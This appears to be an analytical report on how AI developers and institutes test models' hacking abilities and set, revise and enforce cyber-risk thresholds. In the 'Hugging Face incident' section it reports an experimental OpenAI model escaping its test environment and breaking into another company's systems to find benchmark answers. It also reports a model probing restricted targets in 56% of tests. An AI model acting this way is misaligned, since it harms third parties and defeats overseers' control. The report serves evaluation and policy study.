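Outsiders can find mistakes in a public benchmark. When OpenAI ran SEC-Bench Pro, a public test of finding bugs in browser engines, it found that the grading program could not always identify which flaw an agent had used, which limited the accuracy of the scores. OpenAI improved the grading and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its own set of 20 recent bugs in this way, because the company has not said which bugs it chose or how. With so few bugs, a different choice could have changed Astra's score by ten points or more.

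But publication eventually leads to contamination, as it may have done with the Vienna machines. A private set made up of public bugs only delays this. The training data of models trained in 2027 will probably include information about the bugs of summer 2026, so OpenAI will need another set. It will then have to run an older model on the new bugs, with enough turns, to keep the scores comparable, as with new scenarios in its Cyber Range.

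A developer could get many of the advantages of both by keeping the method the same and using new bugs each time. Lee and Brumley have published software that builds a test machine from little more than a bug's identifier. A policy could require the developer to test each new model on every V8 bug above a certain severity that became public in the preceding three months, with a stated number of attempts and turns. The developer could not pick convenient bugs, and it could publish the list after the test. By then the bugs would have patches, although not every user would have installed them.

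The same approach could work for privilege escalation. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 Windows kernel patches, without the source code. In 8 cases, the model produced a complete attack that gave a user with few rights full control of the system. This is a success rate for escalation on a real operating system, which neither the Vienna machines nor OpenAI's single kernel attack can provide. However, 21 patches are too few for a precise estimate.

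Outsiders repeating such a test would also need a version of the model that does not refuse the tasks, so in practice only government institutes and a few vetted companies could check the developer's figure.

Expert-led tests are the hardest to repeat. Once the maintainers fix the flaws, the same attack no longer works on the current version, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the products for now. It reported the flaws to the maintainers, who can confirm that they were real and judge how serious they were, but can't tell how much work Astra did without help or how often it failed. OpenAI could publish the number of targets, attempts and failures without naming the products.

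## How cyber thresholds and tests are revised

When a developer replaces a benchmark that is no longer useful, it has to decide what score on the new one should count as reaching the threshold, and it usually already knows how its latest model scored. OpenAI has kept its cut-off scores private. Google DeepMind has published enough about one benchmark, from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3.1, for outsiders to see that a warning level was reached, that the warning stayed in effect, and that the level then became open to revision. Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold in its main policy.

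### Fifty challenges built from real attacks

Google considers a model dangerous when it makes highly damaging cyberattacks much cheaper. For the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the last 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms, and divided each into seven phases. With one or two specialists per attack, they estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

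The company's benchmark tests four skills that serious attackers need: researching a target, writing hacking tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden during and after an operation. Google and an outside firm wrote 50 new challenges, which kept the solutions out of models' training data. Each isolates a single bottleneck, such as exploiting a known vulnerability. Twelve are "hard", meaning they would suit an experienced professional.

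In the first published results, from 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. One version of Google DeepMind's paper gives the total solved as 12 and another gives it as 11. The counts by difficulty add up to 12, so the higher figure is not an addition error. A rerun or a recheck of one attempt's record could explain the difference. The model averaged about 25 attempts per challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A challenge that the model solves in 4% of attempts would count as solved in about 64% of such tests. The share of successful attempts is much steadier, because one more or one fewer success changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

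### An alert that stayed on

Google DeepMind's alert threshold for hacking first went off in 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company looked more closely and concluded that neither model had reached the capability threshold. It has reported the same pair of findings for the main models since then:

| Model | Hard challenges solved, of 12 | New multi-stage challenges solved, of 13 | Alert threshold | Capability threshold |
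|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 models (2025) | 6 | not reported | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 | 0 | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | not reported | not reported | reached | not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its eleven challenges through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts reviewed the records and counted both as solved, because they judged that the shortcuts had made the work only slightly easier and that the model could probably have managed the intended route. This is more cautious than patching the tasks and recording failures. Google has not published the score that triggers the alert. The Gemini 2.5 models triggered one by solving six or fewer hard challenges, but that was under an earlier version of the framework, so the alert score may have changed since.

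The finding that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold was based partly on new tests. Google had expected the 50 challenges to become too easy, and had worked with the same outside firm on 13 harder ones. These require the agent to carry out an attack from start to finish by surveying the target, breaking in, mapping the network and breaking in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google called the results preliminary but treated them as confirmation that the model was below the threshold.

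The score of zero on the 13 new challenges is weaker confirmation than it looks. If the challenges were a random sample of similar attacks, a model that can complete up to about 23% of such attacks could still score zero. More fundamentally, the new set fits Google's own idea of danger less well than the old one. Suppose the seven phases of an attack cost the same, and a model can do four of them alone but can't connect them. It scores zero on every complete attack, yet it cuts the cost by more than half for a criminal who connects the phases himself. The model solved eleven of twelve hard bottleneck tasks, which is evidence that it can give this kind of help. Google can reply that the bottleneck tasks are tidier than real work, and that its experts considered all the results before they decided. Outside testers also found that the model still struggled with hard tasks. Even so, the score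 on unaided attacks should not settle how much the model could help attackers.

Google kept its safeguards against hacking in place for Gemini 3 Pro. It also retired its other hacking tests, saying they added little to the 50 challenges.

Google DeepMind's much shorter *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) followed three months later. Because earlier models had set off the alert, the company did extra testing on this one. It found that hacking ability had increased and the alert was still on, but that the model remained below the capability threshold. It published no hacking score, so outsiders can't tell whether the model solved one of the 13 new challenges or six. With Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, performance was considerably worse once Google took the cost into account, and even large amounts of reasoning gave no sign of greater ability. The benefit of extra compute evidently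 depends on how it is used, and running more commands may help an attacker more than reasoning for longer.

Google has since added safeguards and restricted access. It shipped Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026 with what it called "enhanced Frontier Safety safeguards" against hacking and weapons misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon went first to a selected group of cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Gemini 4 Carbon, the newest of these models, also went to defenders first, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

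Such a release does not show that a model has crossed the capability threshold. Google's framework allows it to give a model to a few trusted testers even before a full assessment, if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Google did carry out a full assessment of Argon. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on the capability threshold for hacking, elicitation, and tests by outsiders.

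### A threshold that its owner may move

Google DeepMind has changed both its tests and its definition of an alert threshold. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google attached a "specific" alert threshold to a set of tests. Under version 3.1, the threshold can also be based on expert assessments, so it no longer has to be a score.

Version 3.1 also contains the clause that allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company finds the risk acceptable and the model still "distant" from the capability threshold. The stated aim is that "the safety buffer remains appropriate". The clause does not specify whether the alert threshold should be raised or lowered, but the obvious change after a premature alert is to raise it.

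The buffer has to cover whatever models gain between one full assessment and the next. For a test with a numerical score, that requires roughly

alert threshold = capability threshold − (fastest likely gain per month × months between tests) − margin for error.

Suppose the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 80, models gain up to 5 points a month, the company tests every four months, and the score could be off by 10. The alert threshold should then be 50, which allows 20 points for progress between tests and 10 for error. A model that scores 55 triggers the alert as intended, even though its score is 25 points below the capability threshold. Distance from the capability threshold is therefore a poor reason by itself for raising an alert threshold. Slower progress, more frequent tests or more precise ones would be good reasons. But the score on the 12 hard challenges rose from 6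 to 11 in one generation, which is evidence against raising the threshold.

Google DeepMind's glossary makes this clause harder to apply, because it describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than capability thresholds. By that definition, a model at the alert threshold should always be close to the capability threshold. If the company finds that such a model is far from it, two of its measurements conflict. The clause lets the company correct the measurement that gave the warning, but the assessment behind that finding might equally have been too lenient.

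The clause does not appear in the framework's change list for version 3.1. The list covers new tiers and security levels, and the closest entry is "more detail on our risk management process". It does include tracked capability levels, which apply to significant but not severe risks and require a proportionate assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, praises them as a way to manage risks before they become severe. But Google has not set a tracked level for hacking, where the only level below the capability threshold is still the alert that the company can move.

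### Anthropic's judgement without a threshold

Anthropic now assesses hacking outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. By spring 2026, the familiar benchmarks would have been of little use as triggers anyway. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in the widely used Cybench, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

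Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, describing it as "a leap" in finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. The policy has no hacking threshold and the Cybench score was at its maximum, so the restriction seems to have been based on the model's work on real software, such as its attacks on Windows patches, rather than on a score reaching a threshold.

Some people thought the judgement excessive. Epoch AI reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The benchmark comparison is fair, although ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a gap between the two models in writing exploits. The absence of a catastrophe proves little. OpenAI had been releasing its strongest models with safeguards against hacking, and these may have worked. It is also possible that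 the model's abilities were modest, or that nobody had yet noticed the attacks.

Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, so the company could act on Mythos Preview without waiting for better tests, and nobody can accuse it of moving the threshold. But Anthropic could also release an equally capable model to everybody without breaching one. Critics would then have to challenge the company's judgement using evidence that the company mostly holds. Google's alert threshold is vague, but Google had to report that Gemini had reached it.

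### Recalibration or moving the goalposts

Developers learn most about a threshold when a model reaches it. Until then, the threshold is a guess about a model that does not yet exist. Once one exists, experts can read its records, compare its abilities with what criminals need, and discover that the test measured something easier than they had thought. Keeping a bad threshold after that would be unreasonable, and it would do harm, because a threshold that every new model reaches no longer helps developers tell which ones deserve attention.

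Google's definition of its capability threshold strengthens this argument because it refers to extra expected harm, not just ability. If defenders use AI to patch faster, the same attack does less damage, so the score at which Google should worry may rise.

Google's handling of Gemini 3 Pro fits this account fairly well. Google began the harder tests before the old ones were exhausted, published the old and new scores together, and kept both the alert and the safeguards in place.

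Critics can answer that developers rethink their thresholds when an alert threatens their interests. The people who decide whether the old threshold was sensible work for the company that wants to release the model, and laboratory tests are nearly always unrealistic in some way. If that is enough to discard a positive result, developers can discard almost any positive result. Critics can also point to a report, described in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful.

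Gemini's record in biology and chemistry is a better example for the critics than its record in hacking. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in that area, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the capability threshold too. Further analysis persuaded the company that it had not. Google then revised its framework to focus more directly on real-world harm. Under the revised version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on some biology tests.

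Google called the new threshold "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and it may well be. Google also kept safeguards in place as a precaution despite the change. But anyone using the alert to judge whether Gemini had become more dangerous in this field would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A company that reviews its thresholds only after an alert will let them drift upwards, even if it is completely honest. Suppose the right level is 50, and developers are as likely to set it at 40 as at 60. Models soon reach the thresholds at 40, and reviewers correct them to 50. The thresholds at 60 trigger no alert, so nobody reviews them, and the average rises from 50 to 55. The thresholds left uncorrected are the dangerous ones, because they are too high. Google's yearly review of its whole framework could catch them if the reviewers look as hard at thresholds that have not triggered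 an alert as at those that have.

On the published evidence, Google's handling of the hacking tests looks more like recalibration than evasion. The update clause is harder to defend, because it lets the company make changes based only on a judgement of how far a model is from the threshold, without having to show that its estimate of progress was wrong.

### Trying the remedies on Gemini

Developers are usually advised to keep some of the old tasks for comparison when they change a test, so that they don't lose the old standard. If they run several models on both sets, they can find the score on the new set that corresponds to the old cut-off. For example, if models that solve half of the old tasks solve about a fifth of the new ones, the cut-off changes from one half to about one fifth.

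This would not have worked for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored close to the maximum on the old hard challenges and zero on the new ones, so the two scales do not overlap. The Gemini 2.5 models, which had set off the original alert, would presumably also have scored zero on the new set, and an alert threshold of zero is useless. Google would have needed tasks of intermediate difficulty, or credit for the number of stages completed. The UK AI Security Institute gives credit for completed steps on its simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 out of 32. Old tasks also stop working as anchors once every model solves all of them, because they can then reveal a broken scaffold but not progress.

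Running old models on each new version of a test shows whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the test, as it did when OpenAI enlarged its range. The developer should run the old model twice, once with the scaffold of its time and once with the current one, because otherwise gains from a better scaffold could be mistaken for gains from a better model. This costs little compared with training, and it is possible for as long as the developer keeps the old weights. Google could have done the same in biology by publishing whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would have set off the revised alert. If it would not have, the standard had moved; otherwise, Gemini 3 Pro really was less of a concern, despite its better scores.

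Fixing the elicitation plan in advance would address a weakness in the 2025 results. Google gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a given challenge 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200. On 13 such challenges, it would solve on average about one with 10 attempts and eleven with 200. There may be good practical reasons to vary the number, but a developer that chooses it after seeing early results can influence the outcome. The plan should therefore state the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools and how the developer will count shortcuts.

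A rigid test plan can become outdated, because somebody may find a better scaffold soon after the developer commits to one. The developer can therefore treat the plan as a minimum. It runs the fixed test to keep scores comparable, then lets its experts try any other approach, and acts on the higher valid result. Later discoveries can then only raise the estimate of a model's ability.

Published reasons for a change are most useful afterwards, because a company can nearly always give a plausible explanation at the time. If a company published each explanation with the old and new levels, outsiders could see over time whether it ever lowers thresholds as well as raising them, and whether the predictions behind the changes came true. For example, if Google raised its hacking alert threshold in 2026 because progress seemed slower than expected, outsiders could check that claim in 2027.

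A further rule, that a new threshold applies only to later models, would remove much of the incentive to move thresholds for convenience. The model that set off the alert would keep the resulting safeguards, even if everyone agreed that the alert was premature. Google voluntarily did roughly this with Gemini 3 Pro. The rule would sometimes leave needless restrictions on one generation of models, but that is a minor drawback when a generation lasts a few months.

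### Legal duties when a policy changes

California's SB 53 partly holds developers to their own thresholds. As enacted, the law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law allows a developer to weaken a threshold as long as it discloses the change in this way.

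The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. When a signatory changes its framework, it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a list of what changed and why. Signatories also send the office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, so the office can see more than the public can.

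Both sets of rules cover changes to a developer's framework, but a developer can change an alert threshold without changing the framework. Version 3.1 of Google's framework already allows the company to update the level, which the document does not include. If Google raised its hacking alert level, it would not be amending its framework, so California's duty to publish a justification would probably not apply. Google might disclose the change to the AI Office in a model report, but customers and outside researchers could easily miss it. A developer that wanted to bind itself could put the current alert level, and the test it refers to, in an appendix to the framework, so that raising the level would require an amendment with a date and a published reason.

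## Cyber ranges, real intrusions and what benchmark scores predict

A trigger is of little use if benchmark scores do not predict what happens in real attacks, even if the developer publishes its cut-off and never moves it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from simulated company networks, where an agent has to complete a whole attack, and from the few real intrusions in which AI agents carried out most of the attack.

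### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network and works from surveying the machines to stealing data. The steps are checkpoints, and according to TechInformed, the later ones take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 22 has done much less than two-thirds of the work.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, as reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder.

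A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tests one version of a model and releases a later one may therefore be relying on an outdated score.

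The range had no defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The range soon became much less useful for telling the best models apart. The leading American models later averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, reached step 17, slightly further than Opus 4.6 had.

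### Zero Energy

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not plant a way through it, so an agent has to find weaknesses they did not know about.

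AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the agents had no internet access. The times and costs below are those that Constantin reports:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

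An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

AISI also set up the range incorrectly, giving the agents more access at the start than it had intended. The agents had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test starts from outside and inside the network. Until then, Zero Energy is strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a fairly well-built network from within, but weaker evidence that they can break into one.

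#### No warning before the jump

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, nearly completed the cyber range The Last Ones but failed every attempt at another, Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, succeeded in every completed attempt at Zero Energy. AISI had expected that range to remain unsolved for much longer.

Sol scored zero on the Zero Energy range, and Astra scored 100%. If a policy had set a warning score of 30% and a trigger at 80%, Astra would have set off both at once. A warning score is useful only if successive models score between it and the trigger, and here scores rose from zero to 100% in a single generation. The results also came too late to warn anyone about Astra. AISI published them three months after OpenAI had rated the model Critical, and said that they supported the rating.

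Part of the abruptness comes from the scoring. If an attack has n steps and an agent succeeds at each with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability rⁿ. For 32 steps, that gives:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

In a long attack, an agent whose success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99% can go from almost always failing to often succeeding. Agents can retry failed steps, which reduces this effect, but any pass-or-fail test of a long attack will still hide much of the early progress.

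Short tasks have the opposite fault of leaving little room for scores to rise. On Irregular's single-skill challenges, Sol already scored 94% on network attacks and 85% on vulnerability research, and Astra scored 100% on both. Anyone who looked only at those results would have seen a modest improvement. On Irregular's multi-stage CyScenarioBench, Sol scored a little under half as much as Astra. That benchmark was better suited to giving a warning because it could show partial progress.

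Sol's failures are also less conclusive than Astra's successes. AISI acknowledged that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, the true jump was smaller, but a developer relying on the test would have been just as surprised.

### An espionage campaign before any model could finish the range

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude for most of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. People still made some of the important decisions. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works largely for the US government, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, more cautiously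 describes states using AI for "semi-autonomous" attacks.

At the time, no model could complete The Last Ones. Even Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following February, completed only half the steps on average. An evaluator who considered models dangerous only once they could complete a range would have concluded in autumn 2025 that AI-run attacks on company networks were still some way off.

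The range result was accurate, but it measured what the agent can do alone rather than how much it can help a human attacker. AISI runs the agent without human help until it finishes or runs out of tokens, whereas a spy can step in when the agent gets stuck and get it going again. If an agent can do half of an attack by itself, and a person needs an hour to get it past each obstacle, the person can run several attacks in the time that one used to take.

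The group could also try many targets. A model that broke into 3 out of 30 organisations would score only 10% on a benchmark made up of them, but three intrusions might be an excellent result for a spy agency.

An uplift threshold would have fitted this campaign better than a full-autonomy threshold. Anthropic's evidence came from monitoring how customers used its models, and no pre-release test could have replaced that monitoring.

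### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents carried out a real intrusion while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of working exploits, on models with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI agent goes rogue in ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (Zilber, 2026) reports that an experimental model escaped from its test environment, crossed OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The intrusion involved two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI said the model had been looking for the benchmark's answers. Some people saw the incident as a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026).

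OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved, and that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. The incident makes that assessment look doubtful. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Here an agent did something very similar, though nobody had asked it to attack a company. Whether it met the definition depends on how well hardened the systems were, and one success does not show how reliably the model could repeat the attack. But its ability was evidently closer to Critical than the ratings suggested.

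Evaluators could not have gotten this warning from the ExploitGym score. A model that breaks into another company to copy the solutions earns no credit if evaluators notice, and if they don't, its score rises for a reason unrelated to exploiting bugs.

Hacking benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked, but the damage to Hugging Face depended on what the agents would do unasked. OpenAI later built a test for this from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, adding tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to get at those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra, which had higher hacking scores, never did.

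Astra's clean record should be read with some caution, because OpenAI designed the test after the incident and had trained Astra with particular emphasis on respecting restrictions. A model may behave less well in a new situation than in one its developer has prepared it for. Sol's 56% is firmer evidence because it shows the behaviour directly.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards it applied to public models at the time would have prevented the intrusion. The High rating had therefore led to adequate safeguards for customers, but the company's own researchers worked without them. A more accurate score would have changed that only if it had raised the models' rating to Critical. The fault was in the rule about where safeguards applied, and the February rating had left the same gap.

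### What Epoch AI found about Mythos Preview

Intrusions like these are rare, and the attackers choose which ones to reveal. Defenders' experience with a model offers more data. In June 2026 Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview from benchmarks, Anthropic's tests and companies that had used the model on their own software. It distinguished finding a vulnerability from turning a known one into a working attack, two abilities that people often confuse.

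The evidence on working attacks consistently puts Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of benchmark results into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic's own analyses of real software also put Mythos Preview ahead. Epoch AI found that some people who saw no difference between the two models had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's cyber range results fit that explanation, since GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

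The Frontier Model Forum disagreed, arguing that capabilities "remain on trend". Epoch AI's interval is wide enough to leave some room for disagreement about how far ahead the model was. But the trend itself steepened. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It shortened this to 4.7 months in February, and then both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend implied by the new estimate. A developer's buffer based on the November trend would have been far too small by April.

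The evidence on finding vulnerabilities conflicts. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

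The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a very different experience. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Both accounts can be right. Other AI tools had already searched curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The surge in flaws found elsewhere came with a large increase in spending, as Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. To separate the model's contribution from the money's, someone would have to run an older model on the same code at the same cost, which would be fairly cheap for any of the partners.

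Benchmarks can't settle the matter either, because Epoch AI found no unsaturated one for discovering vulnerabilities in source code. This gap matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical begins with finding zero-days. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in discovery probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Those skills save defenders a great deal of time and help attackers waste less effort on flaws they can't use.

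### What a single machine leaves out

Booz Allen divides an attack into seven stages: surveying the target, getting in, establishing a foothold, obtaining passwords or keys, escalating privileges, moving to other machines and reaching the objective. A single-machine test of privilege escalation starts with the first three stages already completed, may include the fourth, and ends before the last two.

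It also tells the agent that there is something to find, which can make a large difference. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that models in Booz Allen's tests scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. One flaw is a very small sample, and the Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's later discoveries show that models can find unknown flaws elsewhere. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat success on planted flaws as evidence of the ability to find real ones.

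The most important thing these tests leave out is probably the defenders. On a practice machine, an agent can try a hundred commands and set off every alarm without consequence. On Irregular's challenges in evading defences, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%, about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex had scored earlier. The set of challenges has changed, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they show no improvement like the one the same models made at breaking in.

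This could make results very different from those on Zero Energy, which had automated controls but no security team. Suppose an agent attacking a closely watched network must avoid notice five times, and its chance of doing so each time equals its evasion score. Astra would get through undetected in about 4% of attacks and Sol in about 3%. The actual chances will differ, and an attacker who works fast may not care about being noticed. But two models with very different results on an unwatched network might perform almost equally on a watched one.

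Single-machine tests also don't measure how many targets an attacker can afford to try. At the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy, an attacker could try a hundred networks for roughly $17,000. A model that succeeded against only 3% of them would still be worth the money to a criminal who wanted one large ransom.

People who build these tests can reply that each test isolates a step that many attacks need, and that whole-attack tests are poor at showing what a model lacks. AISI's experience with Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, supports this reply. The first version of Mythos Preview failed the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came before the equipment, so the failure revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial systems. Separate tests of each step would have shown which ones were too hard for the model.

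The reply is a good defence of using such tests for diagnosis and for ruling out weak models. But frontier models now almost always pass simple escalation tests, so the remaining uncertainty is about the other stages of an attack and the defenders.

Testing models against people would fill the largest gap. Anthropic has entered Claude in multi-day hacking competitions, including some in which it defends a network against human attackers who adapt to what it does. A test in which a model attacks and a professional team defends would be much closer to the attacks that developers' thresholds describe. It would also be slow and expensive, and the result would depend on which defenders took part, so it could not easily replace a benchmark that someone can repeat overnight.

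### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

None of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review would have measured this ability. Several include cryptography puzzles, but scoring a puzzle requires a known answer, so none of them can be an unsolved problem. Typically the algorithm is sound and the flaw is in how it was used. A model could solve every puzzle of that kind without being able to find a weakness that mathematicians had missed for decades.

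The discoveries also fit poorly into thresholds written for software flaws. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to zero-days across many hardened systems. A weakness in a common algorithm could affect every product that uses it, including products with no bugs, and replacing an algorithm takes far longer than installing a patch. One such discovery might matter more than hundreds of successful exploits on a benchmark because of the harm it could do.

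Developers could still measure progress towards this ability. Cryptographers routinely study weakened versions of algorithms, for example with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires. An evaluator could give each new model a series of these, from very weak to nearly full strength, and record the strongest version it breaks. A model could reach the top of this scale only by breaking the real algorithm. The results might give some warning before that happened, unless a single mathematical idea let the model break all the remaining versions at once.
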